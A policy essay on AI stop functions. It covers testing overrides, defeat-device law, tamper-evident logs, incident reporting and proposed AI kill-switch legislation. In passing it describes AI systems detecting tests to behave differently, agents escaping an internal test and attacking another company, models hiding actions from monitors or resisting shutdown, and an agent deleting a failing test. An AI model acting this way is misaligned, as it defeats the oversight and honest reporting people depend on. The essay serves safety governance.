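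Learned software also fails differently from a valve. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* distinguishes the share of time a device cannot do its job from a fixed chance of failure each time it has to act. A stuck valve stays stuck until somebody repairs it, but a learned detector may miss a crouching worker and recognise a standing one a second later. The detector's failure rate therefore depends on the situations it meets. Pouget and Zuhdi add that engineers can judge such software only by extensive testing, and that good test results are weak evidence of how it will perform in new situations. Human performance is also hard to describe with one number, because it varies with tiredness, training and workload.

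A reliability target can apply to the stop channel (the button, the connection and whatever cuts the AI off) rather than to the AI itself. A firm can keep this channel simple and separate from the AI, then trigger it repeatedly on a copy of the system. If the channel works 300 times in a row, the firm can be about 95 percent confident that it fails less than once in 100 attempts. The same confidence in a rate below once in 1,000 requires about 3,000 successes in a row. An automated test could run either number of trials, but the trials have to resemble real emergencies.

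Overseers need a different test, a timed drill. Langer and colleagues propose having them monitor a system for a set period and recording whether they detect faulty outputs, intervene when necessary and correct the decisions that need correcting. A hospital could insert wrong rankings into a training copy of its triage agent and time how long nurses take to notice them and stop the agent. Research on automated cars suggests also measuring attention before an intervention is needed. An ISO technical report (2018) calls a driver's state before a takeover "readiness/availability" and treats it as a predictor of how well the driver will intervene.

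A drill helps only if someone is required to act on the result. Boeing assumed that 737 MAX pilots would react quickly, even though one of its test pilots had reacted too slowly in a simulator. If a rule had based approval on measured reaction times, Boeing would have had to change the design or justify its assumption.

#### Where the answer falls short

Drills cannot give the same statistical confidence as automated trials. To show with 95 percent confidence that a nurse misses fewer than one emergency in ten, a hospital would need 29 successful drills in a row with that nurse. It could combine the results of all its nurses, but that would hide the weakest ones. People also pay more attention when they expect a drill than they do halfway through an uneventful night shift. Langer and colleagues acknowledge that such studies are expensive, that results from one workplace may not hold in another,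 and that it is unclear how often to repeat them after a software update or a change of staff. They suggest starting with a checklist and testing people where the checklist gives no clear answer.

A good result for the stop channel can also hide poor supervision. Suppose nurses miss 30 percent of dangerous rankings, and the channel has a 0.0044 probability of failing when they press the button. The chance that nobody stops the agent is then about 0.303. A channel ten times as reliable would reduce it only to about 0.300. A certificate that gave only the channel's failure rate would mislead the hospital's patients, so a common test should also report how often nurses miss dangerous rankings.

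An update to software in the stop channel can break every copy at once. The formula for hidden failures assumes that they occur at random, so it doesn't account for such failures. For software, a test after every change is more useful than a yearly one, as Knight Capital's untested change to its router shows.

Agentic systems break more of the assumptions behind the average probability of failure on demand. This measure suits functions that have to act less than about once a year, but an office might need to interrupt an agent every day. The calculation also treats the emergency and the failure of the stop as unrelated, but a runaway agent could cause both, for example by sending so many requests that the stop command arrives late. And because no single stop channel halts every part of an agent, an inspector who tests one channel, or even each channel separately, cannot conclude that the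 whole system will stop.

An agent can also gain new abilities between tests, so a stop that covered everything it could do in January may miss a tool that somebody connected in March. The tester would have to start real tasks in a realistic copy of the agent's environment, give the stop command, and measure the time until the last action ends at every firm involved. The operator would have to repeat this test whenever the agent gained a new tool or permission.

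Timed drills help least when an agent acts faster than a person can read. The draft European standard has a section on cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. In some of these cases an automatic limit can take over, much as brokers' systems block orders above a set size. A rule that pauses a purchasing agent after ten orders is simple enough to test like any other stop channel. But orders within the limit can still be harmful, and recognising them may take another learned system. The simple monitor in Dhodapkar and Pishori's study missed about 5 percent of an agent's violations. As a probability of failure on demand, that would be in the range for level 1, but the figure holds only for the kinds of violation they tested.

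## Forbidding, recording and detecting disablement

A test shows that an override works on the day of the test, but someone can disable it afterwards. Feller bunchers are machines that cut and gather trees. Their operators commonly defeat the interlock on the cab door by holding its buttons down with a cable tie or attaching a metal washer to its magnetic sensor, according to *Safety Interlocks Bypassed on Feller Bunchers* (2019) by WA FACE, a Washington State programme on workplace deaths. The manufacturer has still met its duty, because the interlock worked when the machine left the factory. Washington therefore has a separate rule that bars the people who run the machine from modifying it in a way that affects safe operation without written approval from the manufacturer or a qualified engineer.

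The EU AI Act mainly requires that high-risk systems have a stop function. A deployer that disables this function may breach its duty to follow the provider's instructions, but the Act does not ban disabling as such, or selling tools for the purpose. For decades, American vehicle emissions law has banned both disabling emissions controls and selling tools to do so. It concerns pollution rather than emergency stops, but it is the fullest legal model of a ban on disabling a safeguard.

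### The ban on defeat devices

Every new vehicle sold in the United States needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that it meets emission standards. A vehicle with a defeat device cannot get one, as CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, from California's air regulator, points out. For heavy vehicles, eCFR's *§ 86.004-2 Definitions* starts from the auxiliary emission control device, which is any part or software that senses something such as speed or temperature and adjusts the emission controls in response. It becomes a defeat device if it makes the controls less effective in conditions that a driver can reasonably expect to meet in normal use. There are four exceptions:

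- The official emission test substantially includes those conditions, so the test already counts the extra pollution.
- The vehicle needs the device to protect it against damage or an accident.
- The device does no more than starting the engine requires.
- The engine is for an emergency vehicle, and the device keeps it from losing power on an emergency call.

The definition depends on what the device does, so the EPA need not prove that an engineer meant to cheat. Manufacturers must describe their auxiliary devices when they apply for a certificate. If the EPA investigates a design, the manufacturer must show that the controls work as well on the road as in the test, or that an exception applies. The same rule in the eCFR lets the EPA test a vehicle in any conditions that drivers can expect in normal use, so manufacturers cannot prepare only for the published test.

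The Clean Air Act also applies after the sale. Under U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, nobody may knowingly remove or disable an emission control. People also may not make, sell or install a part if one of its principal effects is to bypass a control and they know or should know that buyers will use it that way. The ban on removal after sale covered only manufacturers, dealers, repair and leasing businesses and fleet operators until Congress extended it to everyone in 1990. Repairs are exempt, including temporary removal, as long as the control works properly afterwards. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) also counts some omissions as tampering, such as running an engine without urea if its emission control needs urea to work.

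The phrase "principal effect" would be useful in a law on AI. Suppose a firm sells an add-on that clicks "approve" whenever an AI agent asks its supervisor for permission. The provider's safeguard is still in place, but nobody is supervising the agent. A rule modelled on the Clean Air Act would apply to both the firm that sold the add-on and the employer that installed it. A general automation tool would stay legal, because bypassing safeguards is not one of its principal effects.

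### How Volkswagen passed the official test

From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles in the United States with software that detected emission tests. The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* explains that the test took place on rollers and followed a published pattern of speeds. When the software detected this pattern, it ran the emission controls fully. On the road it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

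Repeating the laboratory test would never have revealed this. Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014), engineers at West Virginia University, put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen exceeded the emissions limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The project's award was about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). The engineers did not need Volkswagen's source code because they measured the exhaust directly.

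After the road tests raised concerns, Volkswagen employees gave regulators misleading data for more than 18 months and blamed innocent mechanical problems. In 2014 engineers improved the software's ability to detect tests by having it check the angle of the steering wheel, since a car on rollers does not need to turn. They told regulators that the update was meant to improve durability and emissions. According to the statement of facts in Volkswagen's plea agreement, an employee told Californian officials about the software in August 2015, against instructions from supervisors. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* records that the agency issued its notice of violation the next month and announced a week later that it would screen for defeat devices.

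Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil settlements, on top of earlier settlements worth $14.7 billion and $1 billion. It also accepted three years of probation and an independent monitor, and agreed to test its vehicles on the road with the same type of portable equipment used to catch it.

That last condition would suit AI overrides too. A stop function might work in an announced test and fail in use, either because the provider designed it that way or because the AI system behaves differently when it detects a test. A hospital could let an outside tester stop its triage agent without warning the provider, as long as the nurses were ready to take over.

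### The American retreat from enforcement

Congress has not changed the tampering ban, but breaking it has become much less risky. The EPA made defeat devices an enforcement priority for fiscal years 2020 to 2023 and concluded 189 cases, 17 of them criminal, with penalties totaling more than $61 million, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Curbs Criminal Prosecutions for Motor Vehicle Tampering* (2026). In December 2025 the agency announced a "Compliance First" policy, which prioritizes quick compliance over punishment.

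On 21 January 2026 the Justice Department stopped bringing criminal charges for tampering with vehicles' diagnostic devices. *DOJ ends criminal prosecutions of vehicle emissions ‘defeat devices’* (Guillén, 2026) reports that the department said it wanted to use resources efficiently and avoid "overcriminalization", and that civil cases would continue where appropriate. The basis for the change was both political and legal. Prosecutors had relied on a separate ban on tampering with monitoring devices, which they read to include a vehicle's diagnostic system. National Agricultural Law Center's *DOJ, EPA Clarify Stance on Diesel Vehicles Under the CAA* reports that the department's internal memorandum cited an argument that a defendant indicted in 2021 had raised. The department has since dropped more than a dozen prosecutions.

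In June President Trump told the EPA to consider giving low priority to civil cases against people who try in good faith to restore their own vehicles to their original configuration, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Lowers the Cost of Living* (2026). The law firm Arnold & Porter argues in *Freedom to Fix* (2026) that this added little, because the EPA has allowed repairs with a "reasonable basis" since 1974.

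Trump went further on 3 July, when he pardoned nine people convicted of tampering offences (Guillén, 2026, *Trump issues Clean Air Act pardons for diesel mechanics*). One of them, Aaron Rudolf, was connected to the sale or installation of more than 250,000 defeat devices. He and his company had faced a $7 million civil penalty and $3 million in criminal fines, or less than $40 per device, compared with about $7,300 per vehicle for Volkswagen's $4.3 billion. In March, a court had already ended the probation of Rudolf's company early and cancelled its unpaid criminal fines, according to the company's lawyers at Sidley (2026). A further round of clemency on 3 December also included Clean Air Act violators (ABC News, 2026, *Trump grants pardons, commutations to 63 individuals*).

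Many of those convicted say they were helping owners who could not afford to fix their pollution controls. That hardship is real, but the explanation fits a repair shop better than a business selling thousands of devices. One of the pardoned men had charged up to $4,500 per truck to disable the monitoring software remotely (Reichley, 2026, *Enforcement rollback, Trump pardons for diesel ‘defeat devices’ raise pollution concern*).

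The 2026 decisions explain only part of the decline. EPA vehicle and engine cases had already fallen from 42 in 2021 to 17 in 2024, according to a count by Land Line, a truckers' magazine. Van Ness Feldman's *Important Legal and Policy Developments Continue to Reshape Compliance* interprets the new policy as aimed at parts fitted after purchase rather than at manufacturers. Many states have their own bans, and a later administration could prosecute some of today's violations within the five-year limitation period. But a ban that depends so heavily on who is in office gives firms only a weak reason to keep their safeguards on.

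Some safeguards are enforced automatically, without prosecution. Modern diesel trucks, for example, lose engine power if the driver lets the exhaust-cleaning fluid run out. In July 2026 the EPA proposed to end these power cuts, which Wolfe (2026) calls troublesome in *EPA finally unveils relaxed NOx rule*. Truckers complain that a faulty sensor can trigger one on a healthy truck. In NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026), eight campaign groups object that drivers would have little reason to keep the fluid topped up. The groups estimate that if 2 percent of heavy vehicles ran without it, which is an assumption and not a forecast, nitrogen oxide emissions from heavy vehicles could rise by as much as 38 percent between 2027 and 2055.

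An AI agent could work the same way, losing its permission to act whenever its stop channel fails a self-test. The self-test would have to be reliable, or users would soon look for a way to disable it too.

### Disabling safety equipment in cars

The federal ban on disabling vehicle safety equipment is narrower than the one on emission controls because it does not cover vehicle owners. It prohibits manufacturers, distributors, dealers, rental companies and repair businesses from knowingly disabling equipment installed to meet a federal safety standard. A garage that disconnects a customer's working airbag breaks federal law, but an owner who does it at home does not, though state law may forbid it.

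The ban also leaves out equipment that no standard requires. It therefore didn't prevent Uber from switching off Volvo's automatic braking in Tempe, and it doesn't cover the systems that check whether a driver using Tesla's Autopilot is paying attention. In 2018 a company was selling the Autopilot Buddy, a weight that clipped onto the steering wheel. The car registered its pull as a driver's hand and stopped issuing reminders. NHTSA used its separate authority over dangerous vehicle accessories to tell the company to stop selling it to American drivers.

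This dealt with one seller, but any object of the right weight has much the same effect. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes is harder to fool, so better detection may achieve more here than another ban.

A law on AI overrides could close both gaps by binding everyone and by covering safeguards that providers add voluntarily. But if voluntary safeguards were covered, a provider could label any feature a safeguard and then accuse customers who modify or repair the product of tampering. The law could prevent this by protecting only the safeguards that the provider lists in its safety documentation and by including a repair exception like the one in the Clean Air Act.

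### The bypass permit

Technicians sometimes have to disable a safeguard to fix it. Under EPA's *Clarification Regarding the Practice of Temporarily Disabling Aspects of an Emission Control* (2026), mechanics may take off-road diesel engines, such as those in tractors, out of their certified configuration for a repair, but must restore it before the engine returns to work. Process plants use a stricter procedure. Under IEC 61511, their main standard for safety instrumented systems, a plant may keep running with a device bypassed only if an analysis shows that other measures reduce the risk enough. The plant must also authorise and log each bypass.

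The table shows how a permit might look for a storage tank and for the hospital's triage agent. The details are invented.

| Part of the permit | Level sensor on a tank | Stop channel of the triage agent |
|---|---|---|
| Written reason | The sensor gives false readings and needs replacing | The software firm is moving the stop function to a new server |
| Time limit | 12 hours | 2 hours |
| Substitute protection | An operator watches a second gauge and can close the inlet valve by hand | The agent only suggests rankings, and a nurse confirms each one |
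| Approval | A supervisor who is not doing the repair | A hospital manager and an engineer who is not doing the move |
| Log and warning | A light stays on in the control room, and the next shift reads the entry | Every screen shows a warning, and the next shift reads the entry |
| Sign-off | A technician tests the sensor, logic unit and valve together | A tester stops the agent before it regains its full permissions |

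The time limit matters because, as the earlier calculations showed, even a short bypass can account for most of a safety function's failure rate. Software can enforce the limit better than a plant can, because a program can withdraw the agent's permissions when the two hours are up, while a wire a technician leaves across a switch stays there until somebody finds it.

Requiring a permit also makes people ask whether the bypass should be necessary. *Don't Override Safety Devices* (American Institute of Chemical Engineers, 2020) describes a worker who had defeated three safeguards on a small loader. He kept the seat belt buckled behind the seat, had disconnected the restraint bar's wiring, and pressed on the seat with his hand as he climbed in. His foot slipped onto a pedal, and the bucket rose and pinned his head against the cab. The article suggests that the firm should consider modifying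 the machine if workers had a good reason for the bypass, and otherwise remove the bypass. A firm that issues ten permits a year for the same sensor can see which machine needs modifying.

AI developers already lift safeguards for particular purposes. Anthropic lifted them for Claude Mythos 5 and restricted access instead. OpenAI reduced them for its July 2026 test of cyber capabilities and relied on isolation, which failed. Perez recounts that the AI company Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents attacked, stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A permit for such a test should name a person to monitor the isolation and list the observations that would end the test.

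### A record that shows tampering

Someone who disables a safeguard without a permit may also delete the evidence. A hash chain makes this easier to detect. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a text, and changing even one letter changes the code. Each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If a manager alters Tuesday's entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in Wednesday's.

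The manager could recalculate every later hash to hide the change. To prevent this, the firm sends the latest hash to an outside party every hour. That party receives only the hash and learns nothing about the firm's business, but can later prove what the log contained.

A hash chain cannot show that an entry was true when someone wrote it, or that nobody left one out. The stop channel should therefore report its own state automatically, perhaps once a minute, and a missing report should raise an alarm. The AI system must have no means of altering the log. An inspector would need the record to contain:

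- the safeguard affected, the version of the system and the exact change
- the start and end times, from a clock that the operator cannot reset
- the person or program that made the change, and whoever approved it
- the reason and the substitute protection
- the AI system's actions during the bypass
- the result of the test that ended it

The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, and providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. It does not expressly require systems to log when someone disables a stop function. Six months is also a short time for discovering a concealed bypass, given that Volkswagen sold cars with its defeat-device software for more than six years before the EPA's notice. Perez found that none of the forty instruments he surveyed fully specifies what a firm must preserve after a stop.

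### What firms must report

Logs help an authority only if it has a reason to check them, and incident reports can provide one. The three main AI reporting laws set different deadlines, but all focus on harm.

| Law | Who reports | Deadline | Does it cover a disabled safeguard that has harmed nobody? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | No |
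| California, SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Only if the model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developers of the most advanced models | 72 hours | Only on the same condition as in California |

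The European deadlines are outer limits, and a provider must report sooner if it has already established that its system probably caused the incident. But an incident counts as "serious" only if it leads to serious harm, a breach of fundamental rights law or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. If a hospital disconnected the stop control on its triage agent for a month and no patient was harmed, Article 73 would not require a report. The article may also have little effect before the high-risk rules begin in December 2027.

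Under California's condition, a developer may have to report a model that uses deception to get past a monitoring system, but not an engineer who switches the same system off to save time. The New York bill that legislators passed in June 2025 was broader, covering the critical failure of any technical or administrative control if the failure showed an increased risk of critical harm. The current version follows California's narrower definition.

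Other industries show that a broader duty is workable. American device makers must report malfunctions that could cause serious harm if they recurred, and European pilots must report many occurrences that hurt nobody. An AI law could require a report only when nobody authorised the bypass, when it outlasted its permit, or when somebody needed the safeguard while it was off. Other bypasses could stay in the log for inspectors.

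### Employees who report a disabled safeguard

A firm that has hidden a bypass is unlikely to report itself, so authorities also depend on employees who speak up, as one at Volkswagen did in 2015. California's SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It covers disclosures to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

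The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors as well as employees, and a firm that dismisses someone who has made a report must prove that it had another reason. The directive protects public disclosure only under stricter conditions, such as when an authority has failed to act.

Such protection may not cover an employee who talks to an outside evaluator. Suppose a researcher at an AI developer tells an independent organisation testing the company's models that engineers have switched off a monitoring system. The company dismisses the researcher, citing a breach of its policy on sensitive information, but the researcher believes the warning was the real reason.

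The law has to let companies discipline staff who mishandle security details without making employees afraid to talk to evaluators, who cannot do their work otherwise. Outside evaluators are not among the recipients that SB 53 lists, so the researcher might have no protection under that act. Perez proposes giving independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence on which a decision to stop would be based. If the law defined what evaluators may receive, employees would not have to guess how much they could safely tell them.

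### Surveillance, trade secrets and unread reports

Detailed logs can become a way of watching workers. If a hospital's log shows which nurse stopped the agent and for how long, a manager could single out the nurse who causes the most delay, and that nurse might then hesitate to stop it in an emergency. The law could bar employers from using these logs to measure productivity and require that names stay hidden unless there is an investigation. In Germany, works councils already have a say when employers introduce technology that can monitor employees. Logs can also protect workers. If a manager approved a bypass, the log would show it, and the nearest operator would be less likely to take all the blame.

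Trade secrets are a weaker objection to testing than to logging. An inspector can time how long a system takes to stop without seeing the model's code, just as the engineers in West Virginia measured exhaust without seeing Volkswagen's code. A log of an agent's actions is more revealing, because it may contain customers' data or show attackers which safeguard is off. Authorities should receive such details in confidence and publish totals. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services will do something similar by publishing anonymised yearly summaries of incident reports.

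The most serious objection is that nobody may read the reports. Knight Capital's staff ignored 97 warning emails on the morning of its collapse, and regulators, who receive far more data, can do the same. For years NHTSA received complaints and manufacturers' reports about General Motors cars whose ignition switches could slip out of position while the car was moving and disable the airbags. The Transportation Department's inspector general concluded in 2015 that the agency had not analysed its data well enough to catch the defect, which General Motors' compensation fund linked to 124 deaths.

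Limiting compulsory reports to unauthorised, overlong or dangerous bypasses would reduce their number. The authority could also have to answer each report within, say, 30 days and state whether it will investigate. The FAA already has to respond to the National Transportation Safety Board's recommendations.

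## Who may order a stop, and what failure to comply should cost

An authority that learns of a serious danger from an incident report still needs the power to act. Aviation regulators have this power, and the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 shows how it works and that officials may be slow to use it.

### The grounding of the 737 MAX

US law lets the head of the FAA issue an order at once and without notice when an emergency threatens air safety. The agency must then immediately begin a formal proceeding on the emergency. Anyone with a substantial interest in the order has 60 days to challenge it in a federal appeals court.

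The first MAX crash was in October 2018. In December, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the problem. The FAA let airlines keep flying the aircraft while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash was on 10 March 2019. China grounded the MAX the next day and the EU followed on 12 March, while the FAA still said it had no basis for grounding the aircraft. The FAA grounded it on 13 March, when refined satellite data and evidence from the wreckage suggested that the two aircraft had behaved similarly before crashing.

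The FAA issued its order without proof of a common cause, stating only that the similarities justified investigating whether there was one. The agency could arguably have met that low threshold in December with its own estimate. Officials with the legal power to stop a product may well hesitate to use it if they approved the product themselves, which would limit the power's usefulness.

The grounding lasted twenty months. The FAA published its proposed conditions for ending it in August 2020, invited public comments, and lifted the order in November. Besides installing the new software and training pilots, airlines had to reroute some wiring, test the angle-of-attack sensors, and test-fly each aircraft before it could carry passengers. Every airline therefore knew what it had to do to return its aircraft to service.

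### The withdrawal of June 2026

The US government followed no comparable procedure in June 2026, when its export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from all users. The order came three days after Fable 5's public release and barred foreign nationals from the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to an Axios report that Perez cites, the company had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down.

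Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The method let users get the model to find software security flaws and demonstrate how to exploit them. Anthropic objected that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

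Outsiders cannot judge who was right, because the government disclosed no specific national-security finding. A quick stop was justified if the method gave attackers substantial new help, but withdrawing one company's models achieved little if other models offered the same help. The FAA, by contrast, stated its evidence in the grounding order, so airlines, pilots and foreign regulators could assess it.

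There was also no published rule on how Anthropic could challenge the order or what it had to do to end it. The company regained access in stages after it blocked the method, so evidence did influence the outcome, but nobody had set that condition in advance. A court might not have helped much either, because the directive was largely exempt from the ordinary judicial review of agency decisions if it rested on the main export control statute of 2018.

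### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a stop in such cases, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It covers AI systems trained with computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices, if the company that offers them to others earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. CISA would update these definitions annually.

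Covered companies would need the technical ability to do four things:

- stop the system from producing output
- end all users' access
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the system down

The Secretary could issue an emergency order after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds of incident: the system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down; it hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism; it pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend; or its unintended behaviour kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.

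A company that receives an order would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. CISA would then have to verify compliance by audit, inspection or another forensic method. The EU AI Act has no such check that a system has stopped.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider the order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days from the order's issue to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it. The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision.

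| | 737 MAX (2019) | Anthropic's models (2026) | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who orders the stop? | Head of the FAA | Commerce Department | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| On what grounds? | An emergency threatening air safety | National security, with no specific finding disclosed | A covered incident that has already occurred |
| How can the firm object? | Appeals court, within 60 days | No published procedure | Secretary, within 48 hours; appeals court, within 60 days |
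| Who checks that the stop has happened? | FAA | No published procedure | CISA |
| What ends the stop? | Published technical conditions | Anthropic's fix, accepted by the government | Nothing specified |

As the last row shows, the bill does not specify what a company must prove before it can restart a system, or who decides. This omission is serious because a company could fix the fault within a week and still have no clear way to get the order lifted. Congress could require the Secretary to publish the conditions for a restart within a few days of each order.

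The Secretary could use the emergency power only after an incident had happened, not on a warning alone. Under the bill, CISA must consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a system down, when there is a credible risk of an incident. The emergency power probably would not have covered the June 2026 case, because users who bypass a model's safeguards with prompts are pursuing their own goal, and the model has not necessarily adopted one its developer did not intend.

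The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that companies have not offered to others. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that agents had escaped from an internal test. Yet Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. Developers must be able to provoke dangerous behaviour in a laboratory without triggering a federal order, but the exclusion should end once a system leaves the test environment.

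#### Where the bills stand

In late November, H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. One of its sponsors, Ted Lieu, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January. If Congress doesn't, a member will have to reintroduce it. Lieu will then be in a better position to promote it, because House Democrats will hold the majority and have elected him chair of their caucus.

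Other members of Congress have competing proposals, none of which has become law. Feldgoise and colleagues list a Senate bill, S. 5417, among recent proposals to require AI kill switches. *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026) reports that in the House, the Stop Rogue AI Act would have the US standards institute develop guidelines for controlling AI agents, and that Republican congressman Tom Kean Jr has introduced an AI Emergency Button Act. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reports that on 19 November three representatives outlined a SAFE AI Act that would allow the government to stop models posing a "serious and immediate danger".

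### California's second attempt

Two years before H.R. 9917, California's legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047). The bill would have required developers, before they started training a large model, to be able to carry out a prompt "full shutdown." They would also have had to describe in advance when they would use it and take into account the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

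Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of large AI systems, regardless of how or where people used them, according to R Street's *California's AI Contradiction*. SB 53, the state's 2025 AI safety law, was narrower. Unlike SB 1047, it did not require developers to maintain the technical ability to shut a model down, according to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill.

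Newsom issued an executive order in September 2026, after a series of incidents with AI agents. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. It convened four experts, who advised on how companies and the state could shut down dangerous models.

California's Government Operations Agency published the resulting recommendations on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they call for companies to have independently verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and for the state to be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also limit the use of AI systems to design their own successors.

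According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), the state would use its shutdown power when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut them down. The deadline for reporting a critical incident would fall from 15 days to 48 hours, while H.R. 9917 would allow 15 days. Requiring a demonstration improves on SB 1047's requirement to have the capability, because an inspector could watch the shutdown and time it.

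The recommendations have no legal force. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with them on "real shutdown authority". Congress could still limit what the state may do. Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states in its original form from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reports. One of its sponsors said in November that a revised version would let stricter state laws stand, but that version had not appeared by the end of the month.

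Because OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco, an order under California's plan could also cut off AI services to hospitals in Ohio or banks in France, even though the governments there would have had no say in it.

### Should officials have this power?

A company that stops its own system loses revenue at once, while much of the harm from leaving it on may fall on other people. That is the main reason to let somebody outside the company decide whether to stop it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, told Roll Call that no law guarantees that developers can shut down their most powerful models when those models malfunction or escape control.

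The June withdrawal is another argument for a statutory stop power, because the government stopped two models without a law designed for the purpose. If opponents block such a statute, the government may still stop models, but by improvising. A statute would at least specify what evidence officials need and how companies can object.

The most common objection is that the triggers are vague. Bureau of AI notes that the published summaries give no measurable definition of California's "emergency" or the SAFE AI Act's "serious and immediate danger." Frazier argues in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Lawfare, 2026) that the proposals leave dangerously unclear who would decide, what they would shut off and when that would be justified.

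H.R. 9917 is more specific, but one of its triggers is very broad. Suppose a programmer tells an agent to fix a faulty program, and the agent instead deletes the test that reveals the fault. The agent has pursued a goal nobody intended, which is a loss of control under the bill even if the programmer notices within a minute. The Secretary's response would have to be proportionate, so a national shutdown would be hard to defend, but the wording would allow some order. The trigger for resisting a shutdown command is much better, because investigators can check whether someone gave the command and what the system did next.

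#### Political misuse

A government could use a stop power against a company that criticises it, or against a model whose answers it dislikes. Under H.R. 9917, the officials who decide and those they consult all serve the same president. The Secretary would also be the first to review the Secretary's own order. The bill requires a report to Congress on every order, but sets no deadline.

Critics made the same objection in 2010 to a proposal by US senators for an emergency power over computer networks during cyberattacks, calling it an "internet kill switch". In January 2011 the Egyptian government cut off most of the country's internet access for about five days during mass protests. The senators then rewrote their bill to rule out shutting down the internet, but the bill never became law.

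Automatic expiry would limit such abuse better than an appeal does. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can suspend trading in a share without a hearing, but only for up to ten business days. An order to stop an AI system could likewise lapse after ten days unless a court extended it. To get an extension, the government would have to show a judge its evidence, with secret details under seal if necessary. The hearing would not delay the initial stop.

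US mine safety law shows how officials close to a danger can be allowed to act quickly. A federal mine inspector who finds an imminent danger can order everyone out of the affected area on the spot, and the order lasts until an inspector finds that the danger is gone. In most other American workplaces, a federal inspector can only ask the employer to act, and the government needs a court order to compel it. Congress gave mine inspectors the stronger power because a roof may fall before a judge can hear the case. An AI agent spreading between computers leaves no more time than that, but an official ordering a stop from Washington will usually know less about the danger than an inspector in the mine.

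#### Disrupting hospitals and infrastructure

A shutdown can also harm people who depend on the system. If the government orders a model shut down at 2 a.m. and a hospital's triage agent runs on it, staff may find out only when the patient list stops updating. Under H.R. 9917 the model's provider would have to notify its users "to the extent practicable", but not before the shutdown takes effect.

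The bill requires CISA to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes the general rules. The emergency clause, however, requires only that an order be proportionate to "the nature and immediacy" of the incident. It does not require the Secretary to weigh the harm that the shutdown itself would cause. SB 1047 placed that duty on developers, and Congress could easily add it to the emergency clause.

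The disruption in June was limited partly because Fable 5 had been public for only three days. A model that thousands of organisations had used for a year would be much harder to withdraw. McEachran advises organisations to plan for a shutdown, and regulators could require hospitals and utilities to have such a plan, which would include keeping staff who can do the work without the model.

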